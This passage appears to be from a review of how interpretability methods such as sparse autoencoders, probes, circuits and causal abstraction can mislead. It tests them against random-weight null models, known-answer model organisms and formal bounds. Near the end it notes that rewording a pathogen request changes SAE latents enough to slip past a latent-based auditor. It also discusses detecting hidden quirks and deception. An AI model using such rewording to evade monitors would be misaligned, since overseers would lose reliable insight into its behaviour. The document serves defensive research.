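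Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which A and B both copy the input X, and the output is "A or B". A circuit with only A gives the right output, and so does one with only B. Both are minimal, but neither describes the whole mechanism. Intervening on single components can rule out both, leaving only the circuit that contains A and B. If X is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0.

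In larger models, researchers can sample alternative circuits but not list them all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits with different structures that did the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of language models. It found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The huge numbers of circuits found in tiny logic networks may therefore not carry over directly to language models.

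### When several descriptions can all be true

Philosophers of science who defend explanatory pluralism point out that explanations can coexist without being rivals if they serve different purposes or work at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues accept this, and tried to count only explanations that conflict by fixing the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation allowed.

Some of their alternatives still look like one mechanism described in two ways. In an example network, one algorithm computes XOR as "A or B" and "not both", while another computes it as the negation of "both or neither". The matches assign both algorithms to the same two neurons, and swapping true and false at each neuron turns one into the other. Other matches place "A or B" in a different neuron, which is a real disagreement about where the network holds that value. The total count therefore overstates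 how many substantially different mechanisms are possible, but removing the redescriptions would still leave more than one.

Researchers have made the same reply about networks that learned modular addition, where earlier work had described two circuits, the Clock and the Pizza. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that both are instances of one mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as different implementations of one abstract algorithm. That algorithm uses approximate cosets, which exist even when the modulus is prime and no useful exact cosets exist. Using approximate cosets makes the account more general but also harder to refute, because a network can satisfy it without using any exact subgroup.

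The reply holds for what both groups observed in S₅, since the same neuron can be constant on cosets and belong to one irreducible representation. It doesn't also make "the network multiplies matrices" true, because that claim and the ρ-set circuit predict different results when someone averages two inputs.

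## Interpretations found in networks with random weights

Interpretability methods can produce an explanation even for a network that has learned nothing. To check for this, researchers analyse a null model, which is a network or dictionary that should contain no learned mechanism, in the same way as the real one. If the same structure appears in both, finding it is not evidence that training produced it.

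### A dead salmon and random image classifiers

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes a 2009 fMRI experiment by Bennett, Baird and colleagues. They put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested every voxel for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods, using a threshold that noise alone would pass one time in a thousand. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass by chance.

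The analysis found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. Both clusters disappeared under either of two standard corrections for the number of tests. The salmon could not have been thinking about the photographs, so the result must have come from the analysis. About a quarter of the comparable fMRI studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 used no such correction.

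Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the same reasoning to image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The researchers replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

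Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, no matter how many layers had random weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. If a picture shows a digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there and the digit stands out whatever the weights are. With random weights, the resulting maps still looked like the originals, and the absolute values of the two sets of maps still had similar rankings. When the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero. Whether these methods passed the weight test therefore depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Developers still run the test on new methods,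 as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model.

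| Version | Word embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

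The automated score measured how well Llama 3.1 70B could judge, from its explanation of a latent, whether the marked tokens in a passage activated that latent. It was calculated for 100 latents sampled from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the two versions.

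The gap was wider in the smallest models, where random versions scored lower. This fits *Towards Monosemanticity*, where the scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The scores are also a poor measure of SAE quality. Using a tiny dictionary with only four active latents made SAEs for Pythia 1B reconstruct the activations clearly worse, but their latents still scored about as well.

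Trained models differed from random ones in how many different tokens activated a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens, which is zero if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the random ones it was usually lower and did not rise across layers. Some latents in the trained models were active on many different tokens and still easy to explain, but in the random models, latents with more varied tokens generally had worse explanations.

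One latent from the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 0 was active on the word "trainers" in texts about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. It evidently responded to the word itself rather than to any of its meanings.

### Why random networks give readable latents

The control suggests that the random models' readable latents come from the input text, because each word always has the same vector in these models. The control has the trained model's weights, but a word gets a different vector each time it occurs, and the latents are unreadable. Any one word is also rare, so text already has the sparse structure that an SAE is trained to find.

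Random layers need not destroy this structure. Suppose an input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse code and ε is a little noise. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The layer changes the dictionary but not the code z, so an SAE may be able to find the same parts after the layer as before it. Retraining the SAE with another seed would probably not expose the problem, because the SAE could still find the words.

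This argument covers only linear steps, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data, both structured data and Gaussian noise, through small random networks with a ReLU. SAEs could describe the structured data much more sparsely than the noise before it passed through the network, but only slightly more sparsely afterwards. This suggests that random networks can create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

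The scoring method then favours latents of this kind, since a language model can easily judge whether the marks are on "trainers". Consistent with this explanation, earlier work found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not occur sparsely in the input, so there may be less sparsity for a random network to preserve.

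### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A random network gives meaningless answers, so researchers can't use it to check whether editing a latent changes an answer correctly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead left the language model unchanged and made part of the SAE random. Some of their SAEs had a fixed random dictionary, and some had a random encoder. In a third group, each dictionary column could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

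In their main comparison for Gemma 2 2B, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, and a fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The partly random SAEs scored 0.69 for detecting a concept with a single latent and 0.73 for editing facts, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 on both. The editing test might, for example, replace latents for Paris with those for Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other facts about Paris, and the score averages success on these two criteria.

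The table shows the results as the researchers constrained the dictionary more tightly. At a cosine of 0.8, training can still determine 36% of a column's squared length.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Squared length free to learn | Variance explained | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
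| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (dictionary fixed) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

No single partly random SAE matched the trained one on every measure. The SAE that scored 0.73 on editing had a dictionary that could change during training, and it scored only 0.66 on concept detection. The SAE that scored 0.69 on detection had a fixed dictionary whose random directions followed the covariance of the activations, and it scored 0.55 on editing.

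The movable dictionary is also partly learned. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any column starting close enough to reach a given feature's exact direction is practically zero. But a column with 36% of its squared length free can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one, which may be enough to edit a fact. The editing score dropped sharply when the columns were frozen, so the learned part of the dictionary probably matters for this test.

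Editing results from the other layers tested are hard to interpret. In layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the movable one 0.509. Both are close to the score for an edit that changes nothing, which would be about 0.5 because such an edit fails completely at the intended change and perfectly preserves everything else.

Across all the layers and designs in their main tables, with three seeds each, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at concept detection in 21 and at editing in 20. The remaining comparisons do not show that the SAEs were equally good, because a test with three seeds can easily miss a moderate difference. The reconstruction result agrees with what Benson and colleagues found for Earth embeddings.

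A random dictionary need not lower the interpretability score, because the score depends on which texts activate a latent, not on what the latent adds to the output, and training could still adjust the encoder. A random encoder is a stricter test of this score, because training can then adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary. About 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

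Korznikov and colleagues also found that fully trained SAEs can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. They tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other designs only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about two thirds of the variance.

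Other tests give mixed results. Shi and colleagues report that a random transformer scored higher than a trained one on targeted probe perturbation, the test that removes latents and measures the damage to classifiers. That score is relative to each model's own classifiers, which started out much worse in the random model. Shi and colleagues also cite a test that separated trained dictionaries from a fixed random one by measuring how well an SAE can control a language model's choice between two people's names.

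Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the partly random versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap between them on each measure. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) already includes untrained autoencoders and randomly activated dictionaries among its baselines.

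### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, like a parameter in a statistical model. They would state in advance which questions q the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions:

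L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

For a circuit, the question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is switched off. D would measure the difference between that output and the original.

Researchers would then compare the result with a stated alternative, such as the same architecture with random weights. They apply the method to B null networks and calculate

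p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Twenty null networks are enough to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048. The paper tests this kind of comparison on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing in every layer of BERT, an earlier language model, but they did not significantly outperform probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT in any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly outperformed those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

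A test on Pythia 160M shows why the choice of null model matters. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, both in the trained model and in null networks that kept its word embeddings but had random layers after them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. At the last layer, probes on the null networks still explained about 38%, and those on the trained model did clearly better. Much of the location information in the trained model's later layers was therefore already in the embeddings. Training also produced those embeddings, so a null model that keeps them can show only what the later layers add.

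The test is easier to use for a whole layer than for one latent. To test 73,728 latents separately with the simplest correction for multiple tests, a researcher would need p below 0.05/73,728 for each latent, which would require about 1.5 million null networks. Pooling the latents from all the null networks would reduce that number, but the researcher would have to justify treating those latents as comparable.

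A null model also can't distinguish between explanations that fit the trained network equally well, such as the circuits with only A or only B in the earlier example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of such explanations and how uncertain it is. The paper argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its answer to researchers who may think better methods will solve these problems without new statistics. It exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses but doesn't yet test them.

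### When a latent in a random network is correct

The salmon's active voxels were noise, and a second scan would probably not have shown the same ones. The "trainers" latent, by contrast, should respond to that word in new text as well. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this faithfully. But the latent's high score does not show that training created it.

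Someone who only wants to find texts that mention trainers can use a latent that detects them, whether the network's weights are trained or random. But a researcher who claims that a model has learned to recognise fraud should check that an SAE on a random network, given the same texts, does not produce an equally good latent.

Two networks can also have similar average scores but different latents. If 90 of 100 sampled latents follow single words in both networks, the other ten could differ completely between the networks and barely affect the average. Heap and colleagues state that they do not claim SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones.

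A latent that appears in both networks may still matter in the trained one. For example, a trained model may well use the direction for "trainers" to predict the next word, even though a random network has a similar one. Intervening on the trained model could test this.

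## What the cases share, and how to test whether a finding belongs to the model

Applying a method to a network with random weights can show whether the method needs a trained network to produce a particular finding. Most disagreements in the earlier cases required other kinds of evidence.

| Case | Assumption | Finding it produced | Evidence for or against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA and an SAE on a sentence about a bank | ICA: components have rare, large scores. SAE: few latents are active at each token | ICA: one financial component across the passage. SAE: latents for single words | Undecided without an intervention |
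| SAE designs | ReLU: a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | No clean latent for some clusters | Artificial clusters with known members |
| SAE seeds | One dictionary fits the data best | A latent for country names in court citations | No close match in an SAE with another seed |
| SAE sparsity | Fewer active latents are better | A "starts with S" latent that is inactive on "short" | Switching off the "short" latent impaired the model's spelling |
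| Transcoder on an absolute-value layer | A few active latents describe the computation | A latent for one exact input | Small changes to that input |
| Cross-layer transcoder on a two-step network | A latent can write to many layers at little extra cost | A one-step lookup table | Weights set by hand |
| Crosscoder on a base and a chat model | A direction of zero length means an absent concept | 3,176 chat-only latents | Latent scaling, and a new sparsity rule that left 134 |
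| Neurons | A rule for which activations count and what counts as one job | 1.7% interpretable in 2023; about 90% of poles with one main job in 2026 | Different models and rules; interventions support some neuron circuits |
| Group multiplication | The network multiplies matrices, or it tests cosets | Two rival algorithms | A proof that one neuron can fit both descriptions |
| Random transformers | A readable latent reflects learning | A latent for "trainers" | Similar scores with random weights |

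In several of these cases, the method lowers its training loss by misreporting the mechanism. A penalty on active latents favors merging two steps into one, and a penalty on the lengths of directions removes weak directions. Before any experiment, an analyst can therefore suppose that the reported structure is absent from the network and calculate whether reporting it would still lower the method's loss. If it would, the method's output is weak evidence for the structure. The calculation shows that the loss favors the error, but not how often the error occurs in a large model.

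### False statements, omissions and double descriptions

Some of the findings are false. The two-step network does not compute its answer in one step, however accurate the lookup table is. A concept that already has 30% of its chat-model strength in the base model is not new to the chat model. An experiment on the original network can refute claims like these.

Other findings leave something out. An SAE without the court-citation latent is misleading only if someone treats its dictionary as complete. That mistake is easy to make. For example, an analyst might take the missing verb latents in the cross-layer graph for the MIT licence as proof that Gemma only looks up the text. Researchers can look for what is missing with a larger dictionary or a second method that has a different bias.

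The coset and representation accounts of a single neuron in the S₅ networks are both true, so no measurement of that neuron could rule out either one. The "trainers" latent is also a correct description, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to training.

A finding can be partly true. In one case, chat training strengthened a concept but did not add it. It therefore helps to split a claim into parts and test each one.

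### When agreement between methods counts

The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that we should trust a result more if several independent ways of detecting or deriving it agree. He called such results robust. Methods that fail for different reasons are unlikely to produce the same wrong result. He also warned of pseudo-robustness, in which the methods only seem independent. In his example, a series of mathematical models had all implied that selection between groups has little effect on evolution, but the biologist Michael Wade found that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection.

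Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate findings are real, and that a method reports 80% of the real ones and 20% of the spurious ones. A finding it reports then has an 80% chance of being real. If a second method with the same error rates also reports the finding, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance rises to 94%. If the second method always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 80%.

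SAEs trained from different seeds are close to this last case when an error comes from the loss, because they can all learn the same incomplete "S" latent. SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders are also all built on the assumption that few latents are active at once, so their agreement is weak evidence for it. There is better evidence for the Texas step that a cross-layer transcoder revealed between Dallas and Austin, because similar steps were found in another model's neurons, which can be studied without training a dictionary. Since the models differ, the evidence for each result still comes mainly from its own interventions.

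Even the tools for reading a result can overlap. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used two tools that translate activations into words. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, and the Jacobian lens first corrects for the changes that later layers would make. The two tools' results looked alike, partly because the tools are identical at the last layer, where there are no later changes to correct for.

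When a second method doesn't reproduce a finding, that counts against the finding only if the method would probably have detected it if it were in the model. For example, ICA returns far fewer components than a large SAE has latents, so the lack of an ICA match is only weak evidence against an SAE latent.

### Comparisons with a null model

A null model can rule out the claim that a result needed training or a learned dictionary, but it must lack exactly the thing credited with the result. A model with random weights works for testing a claim about training as a whole, while a claim about chat training should be tested against the base model. A finding that passes such a test may still have other explanations, and a latent that fails it may still be useful.

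The judge that scores the results may need a null comparison too. Szablewski and colleagues trained models to have odd habits and scored how well each tool revealed them. To measure the scores a judge would give by chance, they applied the judge for one habit to models trained to have a different one. Many of the logit lens scores were no higher than this background level. Without the comparison, a reader could have mistaken them for weak detections.

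### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a case in which they know the answer, though what they know varies. With artificial activations they know the parts of the data, and with hand-set weights they know the network's steps. Mueller and colleagues knew only the labels of their sentences, such as tense and sentiment. A good score on those labels shows that latents track properties the researchers chose, but the model may divide sentences differently. A classifier also typically needed about ten latents before its accuracy on a concept levelled off, so the latents did not match the labels one to one.

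Mueller and colleagues' results show that latents can act independently of each other even when each one affects several concepts. Steering one latent often changed other concepts, but when two latents were steered together, the sum of their separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.98 in every setting.

Additive effects do not show that the latents are independent. Suppose one latent adds 3 to a sentiment score and 1 to a tense score, while another adds 1 to sentiment and 3 to tense. Steering both adds 4 to each score, which is exactly the sum of their separate effects, yet each latent changes both concepts. Additivity helps an analyst predict what a combined edit will do, but it does not show that an edit will leave other concepts alone.

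For larger questions, such as whether a tool can find a hidden goal, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues asked whether the results depend on how the organisms are trained. They made 61 versions of two small language models, OLMo2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each version had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts.

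They used seven training methods and tuned them so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version's. If the tools measured only the quirk, these versions should have scored about the same.

One tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator that did not know a model's quirk tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on average for models that had learned the quirk directly. The researchers also trained student models on the written answers of a model that already had the quirk.

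| How the student's teacher had learned the quirk | Average success on the student |
|---|---|
| Example conversations | 28.9% |
| Documents that embed the quirk | 21.7% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |
| All students | 16.3% |

The students' behaviour matched their teachers', so a weaker quirk does not easily explain the drop. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training may leave traces of its stylistically unnatural data, which the students are not trained on. They also mixed quirk data into part of OLMo's original post-training to imitate how a quirk might arise naturally. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret.

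No simple correction follows from this. The ranking of training methods changed between quirks and sometimes between the two base models. Diluting the quirk data with unrelated text lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons on OLMo, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Reordering the training data had a small effect, but the researchers tested this only on the baking quirk, which was hard to detect anyway.

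The crosscoder results on narrowly trained models should therefore not be read as success rates for finding changes that arise in ordinary training. Kassem and colleagues used one of the same subjects, false facts about baking. Finding such facts is real evidence that a tool works, but the training recipe may have made them easier to find. If a tool misses a quirk that researchers know is there, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that none exists. The models were small and the quirks benign, so the experiments don't show how far the problem extends to deception in a large model.

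### Interventions and the maps behind them

Changing the original network gives more direct evidence about what it uses, but the result can still mislead. Steering can create unusual activations, and other directions can make up for one that is removed. In the group networks, interventions had the predicted effects even though the proposed mechanism was impossible.

Causal abstraction is a more exact version of this test. Méloux and colleagues used it when they swapped intermediate values in both an algorithm and a small network. The method relies on an alignment map, which specifies how the network's activations encode the algorithm's intermediate values.

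The result depends on which maps researchers allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. With maps that unrestricted, a perfect match is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

A small example shows how the map can do the work. Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and its first layer only copies them. Later layers compute a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ. An analyst claims that the first layer already holds the XOR, and uses the map

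φ(a, b) = (a XOR b, b)

The map is invertible, because a can be recovered from the other two values. To set the supposed XOR to v, the analyst gives the later layers the bits

φ⁻¹(v, b) = (v XOR b, b)

They compute (v XOR b) XOR b, which is v. Every swap therefore gives the output the analyst predicted, even though the map computed the XOR, not the first layer.

The test would have rejected the claim if it had allowed only linear maps, since no weighted sum of a and b equals their XOR on all four inputs. Most studies use linear maps, but this restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, which is one of the assumptions in dispute. It could also lead a test to reject a correct account of a network that encodes something nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy without this restriction, so causal tests also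 have an inductive bias.

One practical check is to run the same test on a false algorithm. In the example, the analyst could use equally flexible maps to test the claim that the first layer holds only copies of a and b. That claim would also pass, so the test can't show where the XOR is computed. A match is more convincing if a simple map achieves it for one algorithm but not for plausible rivals.

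Predictions about new inputs help for a similar reason, if the analyst makes them in advance and a rival account predicts something else. Dunefsky and colleagues' correct prediction about semicolons in citations supports their reading of that latent, but a transcoder whose steps differ from the model's could have led to the same prediction.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Checking more inputs one at a time never covers all the relevant ones. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) showed why this matters and then tried to prove limits on the error. They reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active latents before and after. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym in a request about cultivating a pathogen changed the most active latents to ones about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the latents would have blocked the original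 request and allowed the reworded one.

They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The table gives the average over layers for three of the SAEs they tested, and the approximate number of shared latents each value implies.

| SAE | One content word replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 (11 of 20) | 0.13 (5 of 20) |
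| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 (18 of 20) | 0.54 (14 of 20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 (16 of 20) | 0.42 (12 of 20) |

Interpretations were unstable in every model, but much less so in Gemma than in GPT-2. The instability may come from the underlying model rather than the SAE. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements, and a faithful description of a model should change when the model processes two sentences differently.

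Ladner and Althoff therefore measured the gap between the substitute and the original layer directly. For a transcoder, they looked for the smallest number δ such that

‖MLP(h) − transcoder(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

for every activation h in a region around the sentence. The left side is the largest difference in any single entry of the output. Finding the exact δ is usually infeasible, so they bracketed it. A search for bad cases gives a value that δ can't be below, and a verification program proves one that it can't be above. In GPT-2, both values rose in later layers, so the growing gap is not merely a weakness of the program.

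Such a bound can catch errors that a test at one input misses, as the absolute-value layer shows. The transcoder with the extra latent makes no error at the input (1, 1, 1). But if each number can vary by 0.1, its worst error is 0.2, because the first output can be wrong by the combined change in the other two inputs. A faithful transcoder would make no error anywhere in that region.

A small δ still does not prove that the steps are the same. The simplified lookup table of the two-step network leaves out the second step, but a bound on the error in its final answer would be zero for all inputs between −1 and 1.

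The paper doesn't contain an impossibility result, although its title suggests one. Training GPT-2's layer-6 SAE to keep the verified error small reduced the upper bound by about 90% and left an average of only 13.9 latents active. Even then, the program could guarantee survival under rewording for only two or three of the 20 strongest latents. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. To extend them to the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that each block's outputs stay within the region they verified for the next block. For the layer-6 SAE, the regions are still about five times too small.

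### What a benchmark score can tell

Benchmarks apply tests like these to many methods, which makes it harder for researchers to pick only favourable examples. A benchmark can still give different rankings when someone repeats it, or consistently measure the wrong thing.

It is easier to check whether a result repeats. Suppose the average scores of two SAE designs differ by 0.02, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. With three seeds per design, the standard error of the difference is 0.016, so the gap could easily be noise. It takes eight seeds per design to make the gap twice its standard error. The result may also depend on the seed used to train the language model, and few researchers can afford to repeat that training.

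Running more seeds would not fix a poor measure of progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Google DeepMind, where the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mostly by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The team now thinks this taught them little about whether SAEs give an interpretable account of a model, because nobody knew what a somewhat lower error meant. A more useful test checked the prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not.

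Tasks can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but still miss a model that deceives more carefully.

For model organisms, Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models with several quirks and training methods, including student models, and not drawing conclusions from any single model's result. They also want benchmark builders to match how often the models show their quirks and to report those rates. Otherwise a method may score well only because the behaviour is stronger. These steps would make a ranking of tools more trustworthy, but a high rank is not evidence that a particular latent is real.

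### Whether networks have true units

Some researchers think that better tests will eventually identify the right parts. Cammarata thinks these parts are the network's own neurons and circuits. Peng and colleagues are also realists in their theory of atomic features, but they expect the parts to be a unique set of directions that large enough dictionaries would recover.

Some evidence for treating neurons as units of analysis does not depend on reading the examples that activate them most strongly. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable. This weakens one reason for replacing neurons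 as the unit of analysis, though it doesn't show that individual neurons, rather than groups of them, are the unit of recall.

Cammarata also describes how a poor tool can make a neuron look messy. The supposedly unrelated activations of a Titanic neuron often came just before the word "boat". The tool used only the preceding text, so it did not show the connection. The correction is reasonable, but it reveals a risk for the realist, because an analyst with enough freedom to look for connections can find one between almost any two uses of a neuron. Stating the neuron's function first and then testing that claim on unexamined activations would limit this freedom.

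Another view is that the right unit depends on what it will be used for. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between the latents that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. On that evidence, there is no single "sentiment latent". Someone monitoring incoming text needs the latents that detect sentiment, while someone editing replies needs those that control it. Some decompositions are still better than others, because a latent can fail at a given purpose, and whether the network uses a direction is a matter of fact whatever the purpose.

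Nanda and colleagues go further and choose what to work on by how useful it is. Their team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards tasks that bear on the safety of advanced AI, using the simplest method that works. They consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommend building a data set for the purpose once the question is clear. The results of Mueller and colleagues fit this advice. Classifiers trained on labels identified known concepts much better than SAEs did, unless two concepts almost always occurred together in the training data.

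This makes it defensible to use biased methods to suggest hypotheses. If a latent turns out to be an artifact, it does little harm, because the follow-up tests will expose it. Hypotheses that the method never suggests are a bigger worry. An analyst who explores with a ReLU SAE may never find a concept that no flat boundary can isolate, and follow-up tests won't correct that. Exploring with methods that have different biases partly solves this problem.

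Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. It used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs may reveal less. Another is the need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens, including what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

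A monitor can be useful if it only predicts bad behaviour, but an investigation into why a model attacked a real system needs a true causal explanation. If the explanation reflects the interpretability method instead of the model, developers may fix the wrong thing. The forum post *scalable end to end interpretability* proposes training specialised AI assistants to do interpretability. Their explanations might also reflect the method, because training assistants to give answers that score well biases them.

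The realist and the pragmatist disagree mostly about the value of a complete account. They can agree on how to test a single claim, but a pragmatist may reasonably stop before the account is complete if the rest wouldn't affect the decision at stake.

### One claim, checked step by step

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model to handle customer requests. A team trains an SAE on the model and announces, "Fine-tuning taught the model to recognise fraud, and it uses this latent to refuse fraudulent transfers." All the results below are invented.

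| Check | Result | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of the method | An SAE may merge "fraud" with "urgent wording" to save an active latent. The latent is active on 90 of 100 urgent fraudulent requests and 84 of 100 calm ones | Urgent wording does not explain the latent |
| Agreement | An SAE with another seed finds the latent, and a classifier trained on labelled requests finds a similar direction | The classifier adds more support, because it does not assume sparsity |
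| Null models | An SAE on a random network has no latent that does as well. The model before fine-tuning has the same direction at 70% of the strength | "Taught" becomes "strengthened" |
| Known answers | The team plants a fraud rule in seven models, each trained differently, and its method finds the rule in three | The team can't claim that this is the model's only representation of fraud |
| Intervention | Switching the latent off lowers refusals of fraudulent requests from 80 to 55 in 100. Switching off similarly active latents lowers them to 79 | The model uses the latent, but most refusals do not depend on it |
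| New inputs | The team predicts that the latent will respond to a new type of scam. It is active on 41 of 100 cases | "Fraud" becomes "the kinds of fraud tested" |
| Purpose | For flagging suspicious requests, the classifier catches more fraud with the same number of false alarms | The bank uses the classifier for flagging and keeps the latent for studying refusals |

The team could then write: "Fine-tuning strengthened a direction that responds to several known kinds of fraud. Without that direction, the model refuses 55 of 100 such requests instead of 80."
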